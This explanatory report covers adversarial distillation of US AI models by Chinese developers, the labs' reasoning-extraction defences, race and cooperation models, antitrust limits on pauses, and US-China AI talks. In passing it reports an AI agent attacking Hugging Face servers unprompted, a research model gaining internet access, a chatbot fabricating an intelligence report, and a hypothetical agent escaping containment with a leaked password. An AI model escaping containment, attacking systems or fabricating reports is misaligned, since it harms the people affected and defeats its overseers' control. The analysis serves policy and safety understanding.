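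At the end of September, OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* described an effort, first seen in early July, to extract the hidden reasoning of OpenAI's models. The operators manipulated the models' responses without breaking OpenAI's encryption. According to Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, OpenAI linked part of the campaign to people associated with Moonshot but offered no hard evidence.

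In October the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a Washington think tank, collected the earlier disclosures in *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*. The paper's total of 44.8 million exchanges comes from Anthropic's February and June figures, so it adds no new observations of the traffic. SCSP cautions that nobody has independently verified the counts.

### How much 16 million exchanges is

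Anthropic's February figures work out at:

16,000,000 exchanges ÷ 24,000 accounts ≈ 670 exchanges per account

A busy programmer could easily send that many requests in a month, so the average account would not have stood out. But the accounts varied. One reseller controlled more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation traffic with other customers' requests.

Anthropic did not give the length of the exchanges. If each produced 2,000 tokens of output, the total would be:

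16,000,000 × 2,000 = 32 billion tokens

DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, and 32 billion tokens is about 0.2% of that. At a hypothetical price of $15 per million tokens, 32 billion tokens would cost only $480,000.

Such a small share can still matter because developers train models in stages. The main training run uses trillions of tokens to teach a model language and general knowledge. Post-training then uses far less data to teach it to reason through problems, write working code and use software tools, the skills the distillers targeted. When DeepSeek released R1, it also trained smaller models from Alibaba and Meta on about 800,000 selected examples, one-twentieth of the distillers' 16 million exchanges. Most of the examples were reasoning that R1 had helped to produce, and the smaller models became much better at mathematics and coding.

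The number of exchanges does not show how much a developer gained. The developers would have filtered out some replies. Some of the traffic may have been ordinary work, since the American agencies say that MiniMax also used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, to write its own software. The count also leaves out traffic that Anthropic missed and anything the three developers took from other labs. The gain also depends on what the developers would have done otherwise. A lab that could have hired people to write the same examples saves money and time, while one that could not have produced them gains a new ability.

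The February figures are a poor guide to which company had the best model. MiniMax accounted for about four-fifths of the exchanges and DeepSeek for less than 1%, but Moonshot and then DeepSeek led CAISI's rankings of Chinese models around that time.

### Whether copying explains China's progress

According to the Select Committee Democrats, Dmitri Alperovitch, chair of the Silverado Policy Accelerator, a Washington think tank, told a House committee that leading AI researchers consistently attribute China's rapid advance to distillation and access to American computing power. Anthropic argues that Chinese advances depend "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. It says people are wrong to cite those advances as proof that chip controls have failed, because distilling at scale also requires advanced chips. CNAS (2026) adds that distillation lets China's industry lock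 in the gains from each generation of American models.

Toner gives more weight to other causes. She told the senators that Chinese scientists and engineers are "genuinely innovative" and that several other factors, some legitimate and some not, matter at least as much as distillation. The illegitimate ones include hacking and employees who take secrets. Chinese labs' published designs support her point about engineering. For instance, distillation cannot explain DeepSeek-V3's efficient mixture-of-experts design.

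The timing also counts against the strongest version of the claim. By SCSP's approximate reading of a chart of Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, the American lead fell from about 26 points in September 2023 to 3 in January 2025, then grew to 9 by November 2025. The agencies date the campaigns from late 2024, so most of the narrowing came before the copying they describe, and the lead grew during the campaigns' first year. But Chinese labs may have copied earlier without anyone recording it, and the lead might have grown faster without distillation. SCSP concludes that test scores cannot separate the effects of copying from those of Chinese engineering.

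ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, reportedly banned its researchers from distilling rivals' models in 2023 and accepted slower progress as a result (Stan, 2026, *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*). ByteDance still has the highest AI revenue of the six Chinese companies that Epoch AI studied, so a Chinese lab can apparently succeed without copying. But the comparison with the start-ups is rough because ByteDance had far more money, and Zhang evidently believed that distillation would have sped up its work.

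The American labs' new defences may provide better evidence. If copying is the core of Chinese developers' strategy, their next models should fall noticeably further behind. The models released in October 2026 are too early to settle the matter, because their developers could have collected the data months before.

Chinese officials reject the accusations. The Chinese embassy in Washington called the White House's version "pure slander", according to PC Gamer. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, reports that Beijing warned of countermeasures if Washington tried to constrain Chinese models. Fudan University's *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) describes distillation as a widely accepted technique that Americans have relabelled as theft and a threat to national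 security. That is a fair description of distillation in general, but it does not address the charge that companies used fraudulent accounts to get around a ban.

Critics also point out that American labs built their models on other people's work. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* notes that artists, authors and media organisations are suing them for training on copyrighted material without permission. In 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. This weakens the labs' moral complaint more than their legal one, because an author's claim rests on copyright, while a lab's rests mainly on terms that the customer accepted. A company could be wrong both to use authors' work without permission and to break a lab's terms.

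Anthropic also argues that distillation is a safety risk, because distilled models are unlikely to keep the teacher's safeguards and developers who publish the weights spread dangerous abilities widely. Its main example is Z.ai, which it accuses in *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) of distilling American models' hacking skills. Z.ai credits post-training for the improvement in GLM-5.3. Both accounts can be true, because distillation is one way to do post-training. But GLM-5.3's safeguards are weak largely because its weights are open, which let testers remove most of its refusals cheaply. They could have done the same to an open model trained without distillation.

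### The barriers that companies have built

Anthropic does not sell Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. Since September 2025, its terms have excluded any business more than half owned by companies from China or another country it does not serve. OpenAI's terms forbid customers from using its outputs to develop competing models, and in 2025 it began asking organisations for a government-issued ID before granting API access to some of its advanced models. Chinese companies have also imposed restrictions, such as Alibaba's ban on its staff using Claude Code.

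Ownership rules are difficult to enforce against customers who use resellers, so Anthropic also changed how its models handle reasoning. 许 describes three layers:

- Customers with new API accounts cannot edit the record of a conversation with Anthropic's latest models, which stops them from rewriting it to draw out hidden reasoning. Older Claude models cannot read the reasoning of newer ones.
- Automated filters called classifiers look for attempts to extract reasoning and block them.
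- Accounts that keep trying face tighter limits, and since 24 September 2026 Anthropic has charged for blocked requests.

Anthropic reported on 12 October that early evidence showed a 90% to 99% drop in the data that distillers collect. It had also turned away trillions of tokens of paying traffic. That figure suggests that 32 billion tokens may be far too low an estimate of what distillers have sought, though the larger figure may include their prompts as well as the replies they wanted.

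OpenAI followed in November with *Combatting adversarial distillation*. In its internal tests, attempts to extract reasoning from earlier in a conversation succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra, according to O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*. Both companies tested their own defences against methods they already knew about. Distillers can also buy conversations that other people have had with a model, which Martindale describes as much harder to stop than direct requests. Anthropic has urged other developers to build similar defences, since distillers can otherwise switch to a less protected model. The labs now share some information about the campaigns they detect.

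### What honest customers lose

Anthropic's classifiers wrongly flag fewer than 0.1% of requests, but legitimate customers can still be billed for a blocked request and get no answer, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026). When attacks are rare, even a low error rate can block more legitimate requests than attacks. If one request in 10,000 were an extraction attempt and the classifier caught every one, a 0.1% error rate would block about ten legitimate requests for each attempt. Some developers have also had to rewrite software that relied on editing earlier parts of a conversation.

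Hiding the reasoning also makes it harder for customers to see what their software is doing. O'Shei, who writes about software, argues that customers pay for the reasoning and need it to supervise AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little human involvement. The reasoning is often the first sign that an agent has stopped following instructions. If customers cannot read it, a failing agent may run for longer before anyone notices. A summary helps, but it can leave out the step where the agent went wrong.

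The American agencies also advise labs to subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers, so that the collected data is less useful. This could be worse for honest users than being blocked, because a customer suspected by mistake may never find out that the answers are slightly worse, and so wouldn't know to complain.

Researchers are at particular risk of being mistaken for distillers. Someone who studies how a model reasons may send thousands of similar prompts and ask for each step, which is the pattern the labs look for. Anthropic has tightened identity checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, because distillers had often used them to gain access. Chinese-owned businesses lose access entirely, even if they have no interest in building models.

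## How foreign competition affects cooperation among American labs

American labs compete with one another, but they share information about the Chinese developers that distil their models. An outside rival encourages them to cooperate on anything that protects them all from it, and it discourages them from slowing down together, because a company outside the agreement could use the time to catch up. Both effects appeared in 2026. American labs also fear losing ground to one another, so it is hard to tell how much of the pressure not to slow down comes from China.

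### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, calculated how much safety competing teams would give up to be first. They assumed that the first powerful AI settles the contest. Their model works as follows:

- There are n teams. Chance sets each team's capability, c, anywhere between 0 and a maximum, µ, with every value equally likely.
- Each team chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
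- The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions slow a team down.
- The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.
- A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins. At e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

When µ is high, skill matters much more than risk-taking, and a team gains little by cutting precautions.

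Armstrong and colleagues then looked for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no team can improve on by changing only its own. In the simplest case, no team knows any capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety level by a tiny amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Its own win is worth s × e more to it than a rival's, so the expected gain is ε × s × e/µ. The team would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and in those cases it now runs an extra risk of ε, so the expected cost is ε/n. At equilibrium the two are equal:

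s × e/µ = 1/n, so s = µ/(e × n)

If the formula gives more than 1, teams take full precautions. Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With µ set at 1, their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
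|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

More teams and more enmity both increase the danger here, which is always lowest when teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own. However, extra teams can reduce the danger if skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. Only weak teams take risks then, and a weak team is less likely to win a crowded race.

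A foreign competitor adds a team and may also increase enmity. In the model, when two teams have an enmity of 0.5 and don't know any team's capability, including their own, adding a third team raises the chance of disaster from zero to 33%. If the third team's arrival also raises everyone's enmity to 1, the chance rises to 67%. But the model gives every pair of teams the same enmity, so it cannot represent American labs that fear a Chinese victory more than each other's.

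Today's labs sell their models and outsiders test them, so the case in which every team knows every other team's capabilities is probably the closest to reality. In that case, the leader's safety level depends only on its lead over the second team, divided by e. The closest rival to the best American lab in late 2026 is another American lab, so Chinese developers several months behind would add little pressure. If the American labs agreed to slow down together, they would no longer have to fear one another, and their safety level would depend on their lead over the nearest Chinese developer.

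### When cooperation makes sense

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, analysed a choice between two companies. Each can "cooperate" by investing enough in safety, or "defect" by skimping. Companies that cooperate in this sense still compete on everything else. Let p be the probability that the other company cooperates. A company gets a if both cooperate, b if it cooperates alone, c if it defects alone and d if both defect. It should cooperate if:

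p × a + (1 − p) × b > p × c + (1 − p) × d

Five things therefore make cooperation more likely:

- High trust: each company expects the other to cooperate.
- Shared upside: both gain a lot if both cooperate.
- Low exposure: a company that cooperates alone loses little.
- Low advantage: a company gains little by exploiting the other's caution.
- Shared downside: both suffer if both defect.

Suppose two American companies each get 10 if both are cautious and 4 if neither is. If only one is cautious, it gets 0 and the other gets 8. Caution is then the better choice for a company only if it thinks the chance that the other will be cautious is above two-thirds. A foreign competitor might take customers from two cautious companies. If that lowers what each gets from 10 to 9, the chance must be above 80%. If it lowers it to 8, caution is not the better choice even for a company that is certain the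 other will be cautious.

These conditions explain why the same foreign rival can have opposite effects on cooperation. A lab that warns others about an attack loses little even if they never warn it in return, and a common attacker makes the warnings more valuable to everyone. By contrast, a lab that stops training alone may lose customers and staff, and even if every American lab stops, a foreign rival that continues reduces what they gain.

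Askell and colleagues also gave reasons to doubt that AI development is a race. Being first may bring little advantage, because followers can learn from the leader's research and mistakes. OpenAI and Anthropic have much higher revenues than Chinese developers, which suggests that leading does bring an advantage, though the Chinese developers' low prices and free model weights explain part of the gap.

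AI development may also have no finish line. Armstrong's model depends on one, but a company in an endless contest can lose a month and make it up later. Askell and colleagues thought close competitors would still feel pressure to hurry. But repeated dealings help cooperation, because a company that breaks an agreement this year can expect retaliation next year. Drug companies also hurry to market without abandoning safety, most plausibly because regulators, courts and customers punish unsafe products.

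### What a delay can cost

Suppose a lab can release a model now with a 10% chance of a ruinous accident, or delay and cut the chance to 5%. During the delay, an outsider takes the whole market with probability q. A successful release is worth 1 and any other outcome is worth 0.

Release now: 0.90

Delay: (1 − q) × 0.95

The delay pays only if q is below 1 − 0.90/0.95, or about 5.3%. The lab would halve the risk of ruin, yet a one-in-ten chance of losing the market would be enough to put it off. Other numbers give other limits:

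| Accident risk without delay | Accident risk after delay | Delay pays if q is below |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1% | 1.0% |
| 10% | 5% | 5.3% |
| 10% | 1% | 9.1% |
| 20% | 10% | 11.1% |
| 50% | 25% | 33.3% |

A lab that thinks its models are fairly safe will rarely wait, so disagreements about accident risk can matter as much as those about China.

The example leaves out the harm an accident does to other people. If an accident counts as −5 instead of 0, releasing now is worth 0.90 − 0.10 × 5 = 0.40. Delay is worth (1 − q) × (0.95 − 0.05 × 5) = (1 − q) × 0.70, so delay is better for any q below 43%. If the outsider's release also carries a 10% accident risk, that limit falls to 25%.

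Unlike the lab, a member of the public may not care which company wins. To that person, the outsider's release is worth 0.40, the same as the lab's immediate release, so delay is worthwhile at any q below 1. The case against delay then has to rest on the outsider being more careless, or on its success being bad in itself, which Armstrong and colleagues call enmity.

The value of q also depends on how long the delay lasts and who else is racing. Suppose a lab that waits alone has a 30% chance of losing the market to an American rival and a 4% chance of losing it to a Chinese one, so it should not wait. A pact among the American labs would remove the 30% risk, and waiting would become worthwhile because the remaining 4% is below the 5.3% limit. If the chance of losing to a Chinese lab were 8%, the delay would not be worthwhile even if every American lab kept the pact.

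### Joint defence against distillation

In April 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were sharing information to detect adversarial distillation, according to people familiar with the matter cited in Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026). They did so through the Frontier Model Forum, the industry non-profit they founded with Microsoft in 2023. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), which takes a hard line on China, called this a strong first step. FDD's *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026) says the plan also includes public reports on Chinese efforts.

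The labs share information that helps them recognise a distillation attack, which could include the kinds of evidence Anthropic published in February, such as networks of fraudulent accounts. A lab can detect distillation without its rivals' weights, training methods or release plans, and the reported arrangement does not require anyone to slow down. Semafor's *US AI firms team up in bid to counter Chinese ‘distillation’* (2026) still called the collaboration unusual.

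This is good evidence that a foreign rival can lead competitors to cooperate, though companies in many industries share data about fraud and hacking without a foreign rival. It is weaker evidence that the cooperation works. The campaigns that Anthropic reported grew after April, although better detection may explain some of the increase.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

The Responsible Scaling Policy that Anthropic adopted in 2023 required stricter safeguards as models became more capable, and Anthropic pledged to pause if it could not put them in place in time. The third version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), dropped that pledge when it took effect on 24 February. It separates what Anthropic plans to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry.

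The main reason it gives is a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not happened yet. Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons in its announcement:

- The thresholds were ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests did not prove that the risk was high.
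- Governments had moved slowly on AI safety and were giving priority to competitiveness and growth.
- One company might be unable to provide the strictest safeguards alone. A RAND report said that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

China is not mentioned in any of these reasons. Semafor reported that an executive told TIME unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", and those competitors include OpenAI and Google. The decision shows that competition weakened a safety pledge, but it doesn't show how much of that competition was foreign.

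The pledge was also weaker than many people thought. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, point out that a footnote in an earlier version let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor reached the same capabilities without equivalent protections. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause. The old rules also gave it a reason not to declare that a model had passed a threshold, because doing so would trigger expensive measures. They prefer an honest policy to a promise that Anthropic would not keep. But they worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse, and that a pause would have been a more convincing warning than a written report. Many outside observers were harsher and concluded that Anthropic had broken its word, according to the blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*.

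Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving models that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams. It will delay as needed to contain catastrophic risk if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It will also delay to match its competitors' safety measures if every competitor that has such a model, or is close to having one, can show that its own risks are contained. A single competitor close behind with weak safeguards would therefore release Anthropic from both promises. A Chinese developer could have this effect even if every American lab behaved well.

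### China in arguments over regulation

Labs have cited competition from China to argue both for more government control and for less. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the "most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap. In an essay on AI leadership in 2028, Anthropic argued that democracies must lead and should not make it easier for the Chinese Communist Party to catch up. In March 2025, by contrast, OpenAI cited Chinese competition when it asked the White House for relief from state AI laws and freedom to train on copyrighted material.

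Both companies asked for policies that would help them. Chip controls hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors, and lighter rules would cut OpenAI's costs. Both arguments may still be right, but a lab's warning about China is weak evidence of what it would do if China were further behind. Anthropic has not used the threat simply to keep the government away, since its chief executive, Dario Amodei, complained in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that political institutions move far too slowly for AI.

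### Pauses and shared commitments

OpenAI paused some of its AI work twice in 2026 without waiting for its rivals. In August, Axios reported that OpenAI would stop some reinforcement learning for two weeks. From 20 September to 1 October, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models because a research model had gained limited internet access, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

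Labs evidently can pause despite competition, but the September pause lasted 11 days, or 5% to 9% of a lead of four to eight months, so q in the worked example was probably very small. OpenAI also had its own reasons to fix a containment failure. Neither pause shows that a lab would give up half a year for a danger it could not yet demonstrate.

Many people inside the labs want a way to slow down for longer. In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading labs, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, asked the American government to help build the tools for it (Fortune, 2026). On 12 September, Amodei published an essay calling on the industry to cooperate in slowing down, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) publicly agreed the same day (Huamani, 2026). OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, then said the company had been working with Anthropic and Google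 on safety for several weeks (Deccan Chronicle, 2026).

On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump. The six American companies agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, Reuters reported in December. These measures cost money but do not require anyone to stop training. The accord suggests that American rivals can still cooperate on safety despite foreign competition when all of them bear the cost and none loses much time.

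Cooperation among American labs may not hold without enforcement. Askell and colleagues compared two older schemes in which industries policed themselves, one in nuclear power and one in chemicals. The nuclear scheme has a better reputation, perhaps because a government regulator can punish nuclear companies that fall short.

### What antitrust law allows

Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm. A few kinds, such as price fixing, are illegal per se, which means courts condemn them without considering any justification. An agreement to limit output is usually illegal per se, and *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) explains that a joint pause by AI labs looks much like one.

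The risk depends on the form of cooperation. The table draws mainly on Felstead's analysis.

| What the labs do | Likely legal position |
|---|---|
| One lab pauses alone | Little risk, because there is no agreement |
| Labs share signs of an attack | Low risk, especially if an exemption for cyber threat information applies |
| Labs test one another's models | Probably the rule of reason |
| Each lab hires the same auditor, which can order a pause | Uncertain, but easier to defend than a direct pact |
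| Labs agree to pause together | Serious risk of per se illegality |
| A law requires every lab to pause | Little risk, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy |

The auditor arrangement comes from Alaga and Schuett's *Coordinated Pausing* (2023). In their scheme, a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities stops work on it, and other developers stop work on similar models until someone has dealt with the danger. The scheme needs firm commitments, checks and penalties to work, but these would also help a plaintiff prove that an illegal agreement existed.

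An agreement among AI labs may violate antitrust law even if its purpose is safety. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition endangered the public, and the Supreme Court rejected the argument. *Antitrust-compliant AI industry self-regulation* notes that some Supreme Court opinions have treated self-regulation by professions more leniently, so the outcome for AI labs is uncertain.

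Existing antitrust exceptions help labs cooperate on research and security more than on pauses. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) describes a law that gives joint research ventures rule-of-reason treatment and can limit damages to the actual loss rather than triple that amount. The law excludes agreements to restrict output. A 2015 law exempts sharing cyber threat information. In July 2026, Senators Banks and Schiff proposed a narrow exemption for AI labs that share threat information, according to *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (Mills, 2026).

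The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024 and began an inquiry into new guidance in February 2026 (Arnold & Porter, 2026). The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, asked the agencies to cover AI safety and security in the new guidance.

### A real obstacle or an excuse

Antitrust law is a poor excuse for refusing to share safety information. The labs started pooling data on distillation without a new antitrust exemption, and OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's released models in 2025. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, by the lawyer Evan Miller, argues that labs have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. Sharing still carries some legal risk. An article in ProMarket, which covers competition policy, argued that an alliance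 to share sensitive security information could violate section 1 of the Sherman Act.

Antitrust law is a real obstacle to a joint slowdown. Six days after Amodei's essay appeared, four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, arguing that the companies had agreed to slow development and so reduced the value of paid subscriptions. According to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026), the complaint relies on public statements by Amodei, who had written that coordination on pace would need an antitrust waiver, and by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who had said that OpenAI would not wait for one. The plaintiffs may fail to prove that these statements amount to an agreement, but even a weak case can take years to defend.

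Critics suspect the labs' motives. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls their request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, questioned the sincerity of companies that want both more safety regulation and permission to agree on limits (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). By October, the Trump administration was calling the request "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep competitors out (Law360 headline, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). The suspicion is reasonable, since a slowdown could protect the leaders' market position as well as the public.

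The labs also have options that do not require a broad exemption. They can ask Congress to impose a pause on everyone, and the plaintiffs say they do not object to companies seeking regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). They can also ask the Justice Department to review a specific plan before they carry it out. Most experts on a panel in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption but saw value in official guidance. One warned that industries have long used safety to justify anticompetitive standards.

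Even a lawful agreement among American labs to pause would leave Chinese developers free to continue. Anthropic's conditions for a meaningful pause, which Felstead quotes, therefore require labs "in multiple countries" to stop and to verify that the others have stopped too.

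## Cooperation between the two countries on AI safety

By late 2026 the American and Chinese governments had agreed to keep people in charge of nuclear weapons, to hold talks on AI and to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. They have no agreement on a joint pause, and the agreements they do have don't limit what a developer may train or release.

### Dangers that cross the border

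In spring 2026, during the US-Iran conflict, an American military intelligence analyst used a chatbot to study a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East. The chatbot produced a report that the ship was carrying nuclear-weapons parts to Iran. Aircraft had taken off and special forces were preparing to board when a senior analyst reread the report and found it baseless. Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026) reports that CNN revealed the episode on 18 September, citing four sources. The Pentagon declined to comment, and China's foreign ministry said it did not know of the matter.

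Both countries could also suffer if an AI system escaped its developer's control. Huxiu mentions an AI agent that attacked the servers of Hugging Face on its own initiative. Developers in both countries publish their models there, so an attack on it threatens both.

Misuse by criminals or terrorists is a shared danger too, because anyone who downloads GLM-5.3 can use it to attack a Chinese hospital as easily as an American one. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) cites experts who saw room for cooperation on shared weaknesses such as cybersecurity. In October, China's commerce ministry proposed a ban on exporting AI technology that generates and mutates malicious code, partly to keep it from non-state groups. It also called for international cooperation on the spread of AI technology and the loss of control over it, according to Xinhua's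 *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (2026).

But the governments disagree about how to address misuse. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models was for American labs to stay ahead, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Limits on open weights would hurt Chinese developers more than American ones. Accidents are probably easier to agree on, since neither country gains from them.

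### What is safe to share

Governments may want to share information that a lab would rather keep to itself, because a company bears only part of the harm from an accident. Suppose a warning would cut a rival's chance of a serious accident by two percentage points, and the accident would do 100 units of harm to the sender's country. The warning is worth 0.02 × 100 = 2 units to that country, so its government should send it if revealing the information would do less than 2 units of harm. If a company's own loss from the accident would be 10 units, the warning is worth only 0.2 units to it.

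Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, asked whether each kind of joint research could advance dangerous capabilities, reveal sensitive information or give a partner a chance to do harm. They judged shared testing protocols and ways of verifying agreements the most suitable. The same questions help to sort what labs might exchange:

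| What a lab shares | How it helps the other side | What it may give away |
|---|---|---|
| A report of an incident | The other lab can look for the same fault | The lab's model can do this, and its containment failed |
| The procedure for a test | Results become comparable | Very little |
| The test's tasks and answers | The other lab can run the identical test | Material for training a model in that skill |
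| A training method that makes models follow instructions | Models become safer | Models also become more useful and sell better |

If an AI agent escaped its test environment by using a password that an engineer had left in a log file, a useful report would describe the password, the agent's steps and the alarm that caught it. A lab in the other country could then search its own logs for the same mistake without learning how the agent was trained.

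Sharing test methods requires more care. Reinforcement learning works best on tasks that a computer can grade, so a thousand automatically scored hacking puzzles would help a rival train a model that is better at hacking. Labs can keep the puzzles private and still agree on how many attempts a model gets, which tools it may use and what counts as success.

Training techniques are the riskiest area for cooperation because it is hard to separate safety from performance. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a way to train AI on human preferences, partly to make systems do what people want. Five years later, the same approach helped turn a text predictor into ChatGPT.

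CAISI could test GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 without Beijing's help because their weights are open, but Chinese officials cannot download Claude. China would therefore probably learn more than the United States from an exchange of test results.

### What the governments have agreed

American and Chinese officials held their first meeting devoted to AI in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions. Tarun Chhabra, who co-led the American delegation, later testified to the Senate for Anthropic. The Biden administration ended without a second meeting.

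In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments published this in their accounts of the meeting, but they did not sign a treaty, and neither can inspect the other's command systems. Both gave up little by making the commitment, because neither had announced any plan to let a machine make the decision.

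The 2026 agreement came out of trade talks. On 20 September, Bessent and the American trade representative, Jamieson Greer, met Vice-Premier He Lifeng for eight hours at JPMorgan's headquarters in New York. China's commerce ministry called this the first AI dialogue "under the China-US economic and trade consultation mechanism", as Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported. Greer said chip controls were not on the agenda, according to Huxiu.

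Six days later, after Xi's visit to Washington, both governments had published the result. Their wording is nearly the same:

- The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using the Trump administration's name for AI, with the next exchange "by November 2026". It also announced a channel for "SI incidents". ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces the passage.
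- The Chinese version, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), has an "AI Dialogue", an exchange "in November 2026" and a channel for "AI incidents". Xinhua added that the two militaries would conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

Stan (2026) reported in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that, according to the White House, both leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence". The Chinese government evidently kept using "AI".

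These are political undertakings, and neither version creates a legal duty to send a warning. Neither government defined an incident, set a deadline for reporting one or set a penalty for failing to report. Bessent leads for the United States, but no Chinese body had publicly taken charge of the channel by late September, according to Huxiu. On 10 November, Bessent said the two governments were still setting it up, Sputnik reported. A week later the public still did not know who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). There is no public sign that either government has used it.

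The definition of a serious incident matters because minor incidents are common. Huxiu cites the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, which counted 306 cases of AI acting outside its users' control in July 2026. That is about ten a day, far too many to report over a line between governments. But if each side decides for itself what is serious, it can keep quiet about its worst failures. Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, wrote in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* that the November exchange should settle which incidents to report, how quickly, and what happens if a government fails to report one.

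EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026) reported that Bessent also wanted to discuss how to assess models before release. Gilad Abiri's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, published in the Chinese business outlet Caixin, similarly argued that the two governments should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump said afterwards that they wanted "at least minimum guardrails" but had not defined "minimum", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The next day Bessent said the two had agreed that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions".

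Such a rule would not have covered the cargo ship operation, because humans were involved throughout, from ordering it to stopping it. The danger came from trusting a false report. A rule against that kind of error would have to specify how officers check AI-written intelligence before acting on it.

### Companies and scientists

In May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Zhipu, now Z.ai, was the only Chinese company among them. The companies promised to publish, by a summit in France in February 2025, how they would measure severe risks and at what level they would consider those risks intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level.

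Zhipu and several other signatories missed the deadline. A month earlier, the US Commerce Department had added Zhipu to the Entity List, a list of foreign organisations to which exports need a licence. The department said the company's research helped China's military. The listing may have made Zhipu less willing to cooperate, but it does not explain why companies elsewhere also missed the deadline.

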